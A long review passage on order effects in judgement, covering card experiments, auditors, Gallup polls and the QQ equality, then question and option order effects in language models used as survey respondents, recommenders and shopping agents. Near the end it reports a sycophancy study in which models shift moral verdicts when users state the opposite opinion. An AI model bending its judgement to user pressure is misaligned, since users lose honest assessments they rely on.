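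Three blue cards and one orange card make deck A 69% likely, whatever order they appear in. Participants' average answers were almost the same whether the orange card came second or third, but were about 10 percentage points lower when it came last.

That average came from a minority of participants, according to a statistical model that grouped people by their answers. Of 47 people, 33 showed no order effect. The other 14 gave answers 38.1 points lower, on average, when the orange card came last. Averaged over all 47 people, those drops come to 11 points, which accounts for the whole effect. In a version with stronger evidence, where the decks were split eight to two, 11 of 48 people were in the order-dependent group.

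The distinction matters to anyone who consults a single person. If everyone's belief in deck A dropped by 10 points, from 69% to 59%, nobody would change their conclusion. A drop of 38 points lowers it to about 31%, and the order-dependent participants did often favour the deck that the evidence counted against. Similarly, a small average shift in a language model's answers could come from slight changes on every question or from complete reversals on a few.

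Grouping people by the same answers used to measure the effect can exaggerate the difference between the groups. But some people do seem to be consistently more susceptible than others, because the size of a person's order effect after three cards correlated at 0.72 with its size after four. The order effect was also short-lived, since one more blue card after the orange one brought answers back into line with those for other orders.

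Sarnoff also compared these answers with a task in which participants started from a stated probability and saw only one card. The order-dependent group reacted much less to a conflicting card in this task than at the end of a run of blue cards, even when the starting probability matched the belief they had reached during the run. The contrast rule cannot explain this difference, because the starting belief was the same in both tasks.

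Averaging across people can also hide order effects that go in opposite directions. In a 2001 experiment by Richard Petty and colleagues, students read arguments for and against an exam policy. When the arguments came in chunks, students who enjoyed effortful thinking showed primacy and the others showed recency. Without the chunks, both patterns reversed.

Sarnoff's card task can show that someone is wrong, which most auditing scenarios cannot. But its exact proportions should not be applied to professionals, because the analysis excluded people who made basic mistakes in at least half of their decisions, and because real advisers seldom know the exact strength of each piece of evidence.

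### Whether confidence registers the influence of order

Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006), in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, tested whether the order of information could lead people to choose an option they had rated as worse. According to a 2007 post of the same title on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, participants first rated restaurants on features such as atmosphere and parking. When the researchers later presented two restaurants evenly, participants chose the one they had rated lower 41% of the time. They chose it 62% of the time when the information began with points in its favour.

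The 41% serves the same purpose as a same-order control, since it shows how often people contradicted their own ratings when the order did not influence them. The order accounts for the other 21 points. The 41% is also close to the 50% expected if the ratings were unrelated to the choice, so many of the preferences may have been weak.

People who chose the inferior restaurant were as confident as those who chose the better one. Russo and colleagues attribute the choices to a tendency to interpret new information as favouring whichever option is already ahead. Participants' estimates of how much this tendency had biased them were unrelated to how biased they were.

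The comparison could still miss a drop in confidence among the people swayed by the order. If the order only moved people towards the inferior restaurant, about two-thirds of those who chose it would have chosen it anyway. If the remaining third were 9 points less confident, the group's average would fall by only 3 points.

In *Recency effect disappears when information is integrated from independent perceptual sources*, Bagheri, Keramati and colleagues (2025) measured confidence after every decision, using much simpler evidence. Participants watched two brief pulses of moving dots, separated by a blank screen, reported the direction of motion, and then pressed a key for high or low confidence. One pulse was always stronger (more of its dots moved together), but the two never supported different answers.

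When both pulses moved in the same direction, people were more accurate if the stronger one came last. The reported coefficient implies that putting it first cut the odds of a correct answer by about a quarter, which lowered accuracy by roughly 6 percentage points at the levels in the experiment. Confidence did not differ significantly between the two orders (p = 0.3), and if anything it was slightly higher when the stronger pulse came first, even though people were less accurate in that order.

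Confidence did vary with the directions of the two pulses. In some trials the pulses moved at right angles to each other, such as up and then right, and a single key covered both directions. People were more often confident on these trials, but they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 65.7% when both pulses moved the same way.

The experiment had only four participants, although each completed at least 1,200 trials. Its two-level confidence rating could miss small changes. Because the pulses never conflicted, the experiment didn't test how conflicting evidence affects confidence, as when an adviser weighs a good reference against a serious complaint.

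### Confidence and experience

Wang and colleagues argue that order effects fade as people become more confident. In the experiment behind their UECHO simulation, 140 undergraduates judged whether aircraft were friendly from two clues. They completed four blocks of 36 training examples, in which they could learn each aircraft's true identity, and took tests without feedback before training and after each block. Before training, they showed a recency effect of 8.9 points. Some form of the effect remained after the first block, but it had disappeared by the third.

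The experiment doesn't show that confidence caused the change, because Wang and colleagues inferred confidence from the amount of training and never asked participants how sure they were. Participants could also have learned a shortcut during training. In the condition with equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft, exactly half of those with one favourable and one unfavourable clue were friendly, so a participant who noticed this could answer 50 for every such case without weighing the clues.

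*The relation between order effects and frequency learning in tactical decision making* (1998), by the same three researchers, reported a less encouraging result. Across its three experiments, participants learned how common each outcome was and used this knowledge accurately, but the recency effect remained. It also persisted in the 2010 experiments, which used a similar aircraft task. Even if training works, few professionals get 144 similar cases in quick succession with the right answer available after each one.

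Morton (1993), in *Order effects in auditors' internal control judgments*, did ask people about their confidence. 85 experienced auditors and 50 auditing students assessed a hypothetical company's safeguards against accounting errors. Half the evidence described strengths and half described weaknesses, and participants saw either the strengths or the weaknesses first. Morton's theory was that confident people hold on to their early beliefs, which produces primacy, while less confident people overreact to new evidence, which produces recency. High confidence would then change the direction of an order effect, whereas in UECHO it removes the effect. If Morton is right, a very confident adviser's judgments could depend on order as much as a hesitant one's.

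In Morton's study, confidence ratings correctly predicted how order effects differed between groups of students, but not between groups of experienced auditors. When the experienced auditors did show an order effect, it was recency, meaning that later evidence influenced them more. Morton used the ratings to compare groups, so the study does not show whether the less confident auditors within a group were more affected by order.

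## Survey experiments on people and on language models

Pollsters test for order effects with a split ballot. They randomly divide respondents into two groups and ask both the same questions, changing only the order. In a large sample, the two groups should hold similar opinions, so a big difference between their answers must come from the order.

Each person in a split ballot sees only one order, so the results cannot show which people would change their answers, but they do give a minimum for how many would. If 50% of one group say yes and 57% of the other do, then at least 7% of people would have answered differently in the other order, apart from sampling error. The true share could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

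### How earlier questions change later answers

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore was. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports that 50% said yes about Clinton when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points when people had not yet been asked about the other man, and only 3 points when they had.

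Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who catalogued order effects in a 1981 book, distinguished consistency effects, where the second answer moves towards the first, from contrast effects, where it moves away. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) gives an example of each. In the consistency example, more Americans said that Japan should be free to restrict imports of American goods if an interviewer had just asked whether the United States should be free to restrict imports of Japanese goods. The difference was 27 percentage points in 1983, presumably because people who claim a right for their own country find it awkward to deny it to another.

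In their example of contrast, fewer people said that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion when they had just considered a case where the baby would probably have a serious defect. The drop ranged from 9 to 24 points across four surveys. Not wanting another child may seem a weaker reason right after a medical one.

David Moore of Gallup later extended the classification to four types, based on what happens to both answers. The gap between the two subjects shrinks in a consistency effect and widens in a contrast effect. In an additive effect both subjects get more yes answers when they come second, and in a subtractive effect both get fewer. These are Moore's examples, using Wang and Busemeyer's figures, which count only people who answered yes or no to both questions:

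| Type | Question | Yes when asked first | Yes when asked second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Is Clinton honest? | 53% | 59% |
| | Is Gore honest? | 76% | 67% |
| Contrast | Is Newt Gingrich honest? | 48% | 41% |
| | Is Bob Dole honest? | 69% | 71% |
| Additive | Do many white people dislike black people? | 42% | 54% |
| | Do many black people dislike white people? | 46% | 56% |
| Subtractive | Should Pete Rose be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? | 66% | 54% |
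| | Should Joe Jackson be eligible? | 48% | 36% |

The type of order effect is hard to predict from the questions alone. Clinton and Gore were political allies, as were Gingrich and Dole, but answers about the first pair moved closer together and answers about the second moved further apart. Some related questions show no reliable effect at all. In *Question order effects*, a study of political solidarity, people answered one question about government support within Germany and one about support within Europe. Reversing the order did not significantly change the answers to either question.

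### The order of the answer choices

Surveys also vary the order of answer options, which pollsters call response order. People who read the options tend to favour the first ones, while people who hear them tend to favour the last.

A respondent reading a list of options can stop at the first acceptable one, and judges later options against the early ones. Near the bottom of a long list, the respondent is also still thinking about earlier options, which leaves less attention for the later ones. In a telephone interview, each new option interrupts any thought about the one before, and the interviewer pauses only after the last, so the last option gets the most consideration. It is also the freshest in memory.

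In 1984 the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, tested order effects in a list that people read. Interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities a child might have and asked for the three most desirable. When good manners came first on the card, 26% of people chose it, compared with 10% when the list was reversed and it came last. The share choosing being a good student rose from 7% when it was last to 16% when it was first. The effect was larger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, who may find it harder to compare 13 items.

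Krosnick and Schuman describe a 1982 telephone experiment that shows the opposite pattern. Interviewers asked whether America's oil would run out in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25. About 15% of people chose "run out" when they heard it first, and about 28% when they heard it last.

Effects of this size are not typical. Pew Research Center (2019) measured the effect of option order in questions that let people select every answer that applied. Across 21 surveys between 2015 and 2018, the average effect was 3 points.

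### Whether people who feel certain are swayed less

Survey researchers had long assumed that order and wording mainly affect people without firm views. Krosnick and Schuman tested this with 27 experiments in national telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. Each respondent answered one of two versions of a question and then said how strongly they felt, how important the issue was to them, or how certain they were. If the assumption were right, the two versions would produce similar answers among people with firm views and different answers among the rest.

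Seven of the experiments varied the order of the questions or options and also asked about certainty. The table gives the size of the order effect in each, in percentage points:

| Experiment | More certain people | Less certain people |
|---|---|---|
| Oil supply, 1982 | 8.9 | 18.3 |
| Oil supply, 1983 | 6.0 | 12.8 |
| Abortion, August 1979 | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| Abortion, January 1981 | 15.1 | 17.8 |
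| Abortion, October 1981 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| Abortion, July 1983 | 25.0 | 22.0 |
| Trade with Japan, 1983 | 30.7 | 22.7 |

The difference between the columns was statistically significant only in the 1979 abortion survey. Four later experiments on question order did not reproduce it, so Krosnick and Schuman attribute it to chance. Strength and importance were no better as predictors. Across all 31 comparisons, including those that changed the wording, 15 went in the expected direction and 16 in the opposite direction. The one exception was that people with weaker views were more likely to choose a middle option when the interviewer offered it.

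Certainty may still be weakly related to order effects. In a simple average of the seven experiments, the order effect was 14.8 points among the more certain people and 19.1 among the less certain. The difference is in the expected direction, but certainty would be of little use as a warning, since the more certain people shifted more than three-quarters as much as the others.

The oil experiments also show that whether order affects less certain people more depends on the scale. In 1982, the share expecting the oil to run out rose from 28.7% to 47.0% between the two orders among less certain people, and from 7.8% to 16.7% among more certain people. The effect was twice as large for the less certain group in percentage points, yet Krosnick and Schuman found no sign of a difference between the groups. Their test uses odds, and on that scale the shifts were about equal, at roughly 3.4 and 3.7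 decibans. For someone relying on a single answer, percentage points matter more, because they give the minimum share of people whose answer depends on the order.

The order experiments also found no significant difference between orders in how strongly people said they held their views. In the 1982 oil experiment, 67% of people felt very certain in one order and 64% in the other, even though nearly twice as many expected the oil to run out in the second. A single language model would show the same pattern if it recommended blue with 90% confidence in one order and green with 90% confidence in the other.

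Krosnick and Schuman thought it unlikely that their questions about certainty were poor measures, because similar questions predict how well attitudes resist persuasion and how stable they are over time. They suggested that order effects often don't work by changing a weak attitude. An earlier question may, for instance, change what people think the later one is asking about. Someone could then hold firm views on both interpretations and sincerely report being certain each time.

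The experiments have two weaknesses as tests of confidence. Most sorted people into only two levels of certainty, and all of them asked about certainty after the answer, when the order could already have influenced it. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, addressed both by measuring attitude strength in several ways three weeks before one of their experiments. They argue that attitude strength does affect how susceptible people are to context effects. However, a single question about certainty, asked just after the answer, is closer to how a language model usually reports its confidence.

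### The QQ equality

Poll results contain a regularity that holds even when order has a large effect. The share of people who give different answers to the two questions, yes to one and no to the other, is almost the same in both orders. Wang and Busemeyer call this the QQ equality, for "quantum question". For questions A and B it is

p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes)

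When Gallup asked about Clinton first, 4.5% of people said yes to Clinton and no to Gore, and 17.7% said the reverse, for a total of 22.1% (summed before rounding). When Gallup asked about Gore first, the figures were 2.6% and 19.9%, for a total of 22.5%. Among the same people, the share answering yes differed between the two orders by 5 points for Clinton and 9 for Gore.

The equality also held for Gingrich and Dole (40.3% and 40.6%) and approximately for the questions about racial hostility (17.9% and 19.8%). It failed for the baseball players, where 34% of people gave different answers to the two questions in one order and 19% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer had expected this failure, because the equality should hold only if answering the first question is all that happens before the second. Interviewers introduced each player with a sentence about the scandal that had made him ineligible,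 so people also received new information before their second answer.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on a much larger scale in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, using national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each. The science news service Inside Science reports that they used 70 surveys, 66 of them from Pew, and two experiments of their own. The equality held whenever one question immediately followed the other.

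Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum physics, which deals with measurements that change the thing they measure. In a simple picture of their theory, an arrow on a sheet of paper represents a person's opinion. One pair of perpendicular axes stands for yes and no to the Clinton question, and a second pair, turned at an angle to the first, stands for yes and no to the Gore question. The closer the arrow lies to an axis, the more likely the person is to give that answer. Answering moves the arrow onto the chosen axis, and its new position determines how likely each answer to the next question is.

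In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, the two pairs of axes are 45 degrees apart. The arrow's starting position gives a 70% chance of a yes for Clinton and a 96% chance for Gore. Any answer to one question leaves the arrow halfway between yes and no on the other, so whichever man comes second gets a yes 50% of the time. This is an extreme consistency effect, because the gap between the two men disappears when each comes second. The chance that the two answers differ is 50% in both orders, because it depends only on the angle between the axes. Wang and Busemeyer prove that this chance is also the same in both orders when there are more than two dimensions.

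A standard Bayesian model has no such mechanism. It gives each combination of answers a single probability, so it predicts no order effect. A modeller can add the order as extra information, but the probabilities in the two orders can then differ in any way, so the equality would be a coincidence.

### Why the equality does not require a quantum model

A much simpler process also satisfies the equality. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes people who repeat their first answer on the second question with probability *r*, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first.

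Suppose 50% of people would say yes to Clinton and 70% to Gore when each comes first, and *r* is 40%. Then 62% say yes to Gore when he comes second (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 70%), and 58% say yes to Clinton when he comes second (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50%). The gap between them falls from 20 points to 4, much as it did in the real poll.

The two answers can differ only when a person doesn't repeat, which happens 60% of the time. Two fresh answers differ with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 50%, whichever question comes first. The total is 0.6 × 50% = 30% in either order, so the equality holds exactly.

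Repetition can't fully explain order effects in people. It always pulls the second answer towards the first, so it can't produce the contrast effect for Gingrich and Dole. It also predicts that order effects grow with the gap between people's answers to the two questions when each is asked first. Kang notes that the 2014 survey data show almost no such relationship, with a correlation of 0.04.

Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, propose another classical explanation. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling examples and counting how many fit. The examples they counted for the first question stay active in memory, so people are more likely to recall them again for the second. This produces an order effect whenever the two questions are related and still satisfies the equality. In the model's basic formula, both answers shift by the same amount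 in the same direction, which resembles the questions about racial hostility more than the poll about Clinton and Gore.

Researchers also disagree about whether the quantum model fits what people do when they answer the same question twice. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (*Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, 2014) point out that people usually repeat their earlier answer, even with another question in between. The standard quantum model cannot produce both this repetition and an order effect, because the question in between should make the earlier answer uncertain again. Busemeyer and Wang (*Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, 2017) tested that prediction on 325 people and 12 sets of issues, and report that the results support it.

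The equality describes a pattern in human answers, so researchers can use it to check a language model's simulation of those answers. Answers that satisfy it may still depend on order, and satisfying it doesn't show how a person or a model arrived at them.

### Putting the same test to a language model

Kang applied the test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, using 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from real surveys, three were copies of survey pairs with the names changed, and five were new. The copies tested whether the model had memorised the published polls. They showed no clear sign of memorisation, but three pairs are too few to rule it out.

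The model answered each pair of questions in a conversation. Kang recorded the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers to the first question, then asked the second question in two versions of the conversation, one for each first answer. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probabilities of the second answers that followed it gives the probability of each of the four combinations. Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions reversed. Because Kang used the model's probabilities instead of sampling replies, random variation between runs doesn't affect the comparison of the two orders.

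Order often had a large effect. In 12 of the 18 pairs, the probability of a yes changed by more than 30 percentage points for at least one question. In four pairs, it changed by less than 3 points for both questions. The shifts in Moore's four polls were between 3 and 13 points.

The model also failed to reproduce the QQ equality. Kang counted a pair of questions as satisfying it if the chance of answering the two differently changed by no more than 2 percentage points between the orders. Thirteen of the 18 pairs failed, including six of the ten from real surveys. This standard is strict, and Wang and Busemeyer's two laboratory experiments would also have failed it. They missed equality by 4 and 8 points, which was within sampling error for groups of about 110 people. But on four of the six real survey pairs that failed, the model missed by between 18 and 98 points.

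A pair of questions can pass this test despite a large order effect. For one pair that passed, the model said yes to both questions with probability 39% and no to both with probability 61% in one order. In the other order, it said no to both every time. Reversing the questions moved each answer by 39 percentage points, but the equality still held exactly because the two answers always matched in both orders.

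### Why the probabilities are not a survey

For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. Kang calls such pairs saturated. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent in a particular year did little to reduce saturation, since seven of the eight pairs tested this way were saturated.

A 60% result in a poll means that about 60 in every 100 respondents gave that answer. Researchers who use a language model in place of respondents often interpret its probabilities the same way. But a model that gives one answer with 99.9% probability behaves like a single respondent with a firm opinion. About 999 of every 1,000 replies drawn from it would be the same, however divided the public is.

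Moderate figures can be just as misleading. For 13 of the pairs, Kang labelled the answers A and B, then repeated the test with the labels swapped and averaged the results. If a model is nearly certain to choose yes under one labelling and no under the other, the average is about 50%, the same figure an evenly divided public would give.

Swapping the labels changed whether the equality held for four of the 13 pairs. For one pair from a 1997 survey, the chance of different answers was 56 points lower in the first order under one labelling and 92 points higher under the other. The average of the two, 18 points higher, is far from either result. A study of question order that uses only one labelling could therefore report an effect that depends on which letter labels which answer.

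The role given to the model could matter as much as the labels. For one pair of questions from 1979, order made almost no difference when Kang asked the model directly. When the model answered as a respondent from that year, its two answers always matched in one order and always differed in the other.

Kang tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, so the results don't show that every model behaves this way. The models behind the leading chatbots are far larger. Kang also didn't establish why the model was so certain. Training a model to follow instructions may lead to firmer answers, and some questions may have an obvious answer for the model. The results are a reason to check how widely a model's answers vary before treating them as answers from a population. They are also an early indication that a model can give a near-certain output probability to an answer that reverses when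 the order changes.

Drawing many replies at random from one model would not solve the problem, because the variety would come from a single source, whereas a poll's comes from differences between people. Kang suggests combining different personas or models and reporting results for each as well as the total, because order effects in opposite directions can cancel in the total.

### Which human patterns models reproduce

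The evidence is better for option order than for question order. Kang summarises a study by Rupprecht and colleagues that put questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to 18 language models. The study covered ten kinds of change to the questions and 334,800 simulated interviews. Almost all the models favoured the options at the end of the list, a recency effect.

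People also show recency, favouring the last options, but mainly when they hear the list. A model receives the options as text, so it is most like a person reading them from a card, but such readers usually favour the first options. The usual explanation for recency in telephone interviews does not apply to models, because a model has the whole list available before it answers. Similar biases in people and models can therefore have different causes, and a remedy for one, such as giving respondents the list in writing, may not work for the other.

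Recency is not a general rule for models either. Grok 3, as described earlier, chose the first of four meaningless identifiers every time. Kang cites research on personality questionnaires in which question order mattered more for some models than for others.

Like people, models are therefore sensitive to the order of both questions and options, and some are biased in the same direction as respondents to telephone polls. The one model tested for the QQ equality did not reproduce it. Its answers also lacked the spread of opinion found in human samples, and its shifts were often several times larger than those in the polls. A company that tested a questionnaire on customers simulated by such a model could conclude that question order has a very large effect, or none, when the effect on real customers would be a few percentage points.

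## Experiments that reorder the options

When researchers reorder a list of choices and change nothing else, some models recommend a different option nearly every time and others hardly ever do. The effect first drew attention in multiple-choice tests. *Consider, Then Choose* describes research from 2023 and 2024 which found that answers changed with the order of the options, largely because models favoured particular option letters.

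### Good options and poor ones

The paint colour test was half of a larger study by Yin and colleagues. In the other half, the same three models picked the strongest candidate from model-written résumés for mechanical engineers, nurses, journalists and estate agents. The researchers sorted the colours and résumés into four tiers of quality. They compared options of similar quality, showing each model every pair and every set of three in every possible order.

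With pairs, the direction of the bias depended on quality. Every model favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The models differed in where the switch came:

| Model | Colours: tiers with primacy | Résumés: tiers with primacy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Best two of four | Best one of four |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Best one of four | Best one of four |
| Llama 3 8B | Best three of four | Best two of four |

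All the other tiers showed recency.

When given three options, some models favoured the middle one. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour in the second-worst tier, and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 83% of the time in the worst tier. GPT-4o-mini also preferred the middle résumé in three of the four tiers. But with colours in the second-best tier, Llama 3 8B split its choices evenly between the first and last options.

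A person who reads down a list and takes the first option that is good enough would show the same switch from primacy to recency. But a model has the whole list before it answers, and the experiment didn't test why the switch occurs. Yin and colleagues know of no earlier report of the switch in people or models. It leaves users without a simple correction, because someone who has learned to distrust the first option would adjust the wrong way whenever the choices are poor.

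Order influenced the choice of résumé more than the candidate's gender did in all three models. For Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, order had less influence on résumé choices than on colour choices, mainly because these models strongly preferred certain candidates' names. A name is as irrelevant as a place in the list, but a strong preference of any kind reduces the effect of order.

All three models are small and date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current chatbots. The study's method for separating harmless order effects from harmful ones applies to any model.

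### Breaking a tie or overturning a preference

Order effects do harm when a model rates one option higher but recommends the other because of its position. If the model rates both options equally, it has to choose somehow, and always taking the first does no harm.

A model with a weak preference can make the same choices as a model with none. In Yin and colleagues' invented example, option A is worth 5, option B is worth 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2, so the model chooses whichever option comes first. It would do the same if both options were worth exactly 5, so an experimenter who sees only these choices cannot tell that the model prefers B.

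Randomness makes the preference visible. Suppose that raising the temperature adds a random amount, drawn uniformly from −0.4 to +0.4, to the value of the first option. When A is first, it starts 0.1 ahead and wins if the random amount is above −0.1, which covers 0.5 of the 0.8 range, or 62.5%. When B is first, it starts 0.3 ahead and wins if the amount is above −0.3, which covers 87.5%. If the options were worth the same, whichever came first would win 75% of the time.

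| Case | A wins when first | B wins when first | B's share over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| B worth more, no noise | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| B worth more, with noise | 62.5% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Equal values, with noise | 75% | 75% | 50% |

Yin and colleagues sort preferences into three kinds. A preference is robust if the model picks the same option in both orders at temperature zero. It is fragile if the model's choice at temperature zero depends on the order, but at temperature one it picks one option more than half the time. The model is indifferent if it picks neither option more often at temperature one.

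For colours, order decided the choice at temperature zero in all 12 combinations of model and tier. At temperature one, eight of the 12 showed a statistically significant preference, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. Three of the eight had p-values below one in a million. In one résumé comparison, the model chose one candidate 60% of the time and the other 40%. Order had therefore been overriding real preferences, at least in the sense of what the model tends to choose. The other four combinations could be ties or preferences too weak to detect.

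Order can overturn a preference only if the gap between the options is smaller than the bonus for position. If B were worth 5.3, it would win even when listed second. In the original example, the user who gets A loses 0.1, so an overturned preference is not necessarily bad advice. The problem becomes serious if the bonus is larger than differences the user would care about.

### Films, products and hotels

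Recommendation systems usually deal with longer lists. In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Bito, Ren and He (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B which films or books a person had liked and asked it to rank a list of candidates. They then reversed the order of the candidates and asked again. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

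For films, agreement fell from 0.67 with 10 candidates to 0.55 with 20 and 0.47 with 30. This means the share of pairs that changed places rose from about one in six to more than one in four. For books, agreement fell from 0.55 to 0.47.

Some of those pairs would have changed places anyway, because the model's output is partly random. One set of ten-item lists stayed in the same order from run to run, so it can serve as a control. Repeated rankings of those lists agreed at 0.90, compared with 0.67 to 0.71 for similar shuffled lists. Chance therefore reordered about 5% of pairs, and shuffling raised this to about 15%.

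Reasoning at length before answering doesn't remove order effects. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lists of musical products, each list containing one item known to suit the user. The model ranked that item noticeably higher when it came first in the list than when it came 10th or 20th. Because the suitable item was known, the result shows that order can make recommendations worse, not just different.

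Unlike a recommender, a shopping agent buys the product itself. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested agents built on leading models of the time, with products in randomised positions. Position had large effects that differed between models, and changing the shopping interface did not easily reduce them. Agents' behaviour also changed when a company upgraded its model, so the best place on the page for a seller's product could change with the next release.

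Later evidence on hotels shows a smaller effect. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models chose among five hotels. They recommended a hotel 2.1 percentage points less often when it was second in the list than when it was first. The gap from first place was 2.4 points for third place, 3.6 for fourth and 3.7 for fifth. If a model recommends exactly one hotel each time, it picks the first about 22% of the time and the fifth about 19%, compared with 20% for each if there were no bias.

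Most of the models in that average were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. On the same assumption, the model would choose the first hotel about 41% of the time and each of the others about 15%. The audit could not separate the effect of coming first from a preference for the letter attached to the first hotel, because the models did not provide the output probabilities it needed.

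Models can show less position bias than people. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models chose about equally often from every position when the list was in random order and they had no information about others' choices. Human participants showed a stronger bias. Equal shares rule out a systematic preference for one position, but order could still affect individual choices, because a model could change its choice every time someone shuffles the list and still choose equally often from each position.

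*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) tests whether a model keeps the same preference between two items when the list changes, whether its preferences form a coherent ranking, and whether the final ranking stays the same.

### Why order matters more in longer lists

*Consider, Then Choose* measures how the flip rate grows with the number of options. It tests decision models, which return one of the listed options with a probability and write no text. Two ordinary language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, served as decision models for this test by assigning probabilities to the option letters. Their task was to identify what a bank customer was asking about or which newsgroup a message came from. The results are averages over both models and both tasks, with one shuffle per question:

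| Options | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1% | 95.8% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 89.8% |
| 8 | 8.5% | 84.4% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 79.3% |
| 16 | 14.0% | 77.0% |
| 20 | 14.4% | 73.0% |

To find out why, the researchers asked each model about every option separately, as a yes-or-no question, so that order could not affect the answer. They converted the answers into a probability for each option. With 20 options, the top three usually held almost all of the probability. In more than 90% of flips, at least one of the two answers came from those three. Reordering mostly switched the model's choice among a few options it rated highly, and rarely between two it rated poorly.

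For Qwen3-8B, the flip rate depended heavily on how far ahead the favourite was. More than a third of answers flipped when the favourite's separately measured probability was below 80%, compared with 7% when it was at least 99.9%. The favourite's probability was below 90% on 7% of questions with two options, and this share rose to 24% with 20 options. A longer list makes it more likely that another option comes close to the favourite, and a small bonus for position can then change the result.

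Position bonuses cannot explain everything, however. The researchers also shuffled only part of each 20-option list:

| Options shuffled | Flip rate, Qwen3-8B | Flip rate, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| The top three only | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| The other 17 only | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| All 20 | 17.8% | 11.0% |

Rearranging the options the model had effectively ruled out changed about as many answers as rearranging its favourites. When the ruled-out options were rearranged, the top three kept their positions and letters, so a preference for a position or letter could not have caused the changes. If the same happens with ordinary advice, the order in which a renter lists unsuitable flats could affect which of the good ones a model recommends.

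The number of options matters less than how hard the choice is. Qwen3-8B flipped on 17.0% of the banking questions, which had 20 options each, but on 44.4% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult academic test with ten options per question. GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, flipped on 5.9% and 27.7% respectively. Luna gave the same answer whenever the researchers repeated an identical request, so random variation between runs does not explain its flips.

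Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, extended the lists from five options to 160, using mostly small open models. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, but this alone doesn't show an order effect, because longer lists also contain more wrong answers. To isolate order, they kept the wrong answers fixed and moved only the right one. The models chose it less often the later it appeared, and this disadvantage grew with list length.

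In a further experiment to trace how this happens, Lin and colleagues identified the wrong answer that a model favoured when the right one was missing, then inserted the right answer at different places among 80 options. An early right answer usually displaced the wrong favourite, but the favourite survived more often when the right answer came late. The models still tended to choose early options when the researchers reversed the numbering, so a preference for low numbers was not the cause.

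Longer prompts were not the main cause either. Adding about 7,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of irrelevant text raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 1.5 points, but lowered its accuracy on medical records by 8.5 points. Length may therefore contribute in some tasks.

### Where order changes little

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, most of them recent, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. The models read 240 short first-person accounts of an action, such as pouring water on an open wound to clean it, and judged whether the action was morally wrong or acceptable. Each model judged each account 21 times with the two verdicts in one order and 12 times with the order reversed.

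Putting a verdict first made models choose it only 2.1 percentage points more often. In 82.7% of model-account pairs, the verdict was the same all 33 times, so neither order nor chance changed it. Pressure from the user, the study's main subject, had a much larger effect, shifting verdicts by 12 to 13 points on average when users stated the opposite opinion.

The 2.1-point average effect must come entirely from the 17.3% of combinations where the verdict varied, so the average among those is about 12 points. As in Sarnoff's card experiment, a minority of cases produces the small overall average, but here those cases are questions on which the model was already giving mixed answers. Users therefore have little reason to worry about the order of the verdicts unless their moral question is finely balanced.

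Option order also has small effects on recommendations. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of five academic papers or products, one of which was measurably better than the rest. The best product, for instance, met all of the shopper's requirements, while each of the others missed one. The researchers then moved one of the weaker options to first or last place.

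When the options were reordered, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 kept the same choice in 92% to 100% of cases, and their accuracy changed by no more than 3 points. These changes may overstate the effect of order, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the comparison has no control in which the order stayed the same. False credentials had far more influence. When a weaker paper carried a false affiliation with a prestigious laboratory, Gemini 3 Pro kept its original choice only 58% of the time.

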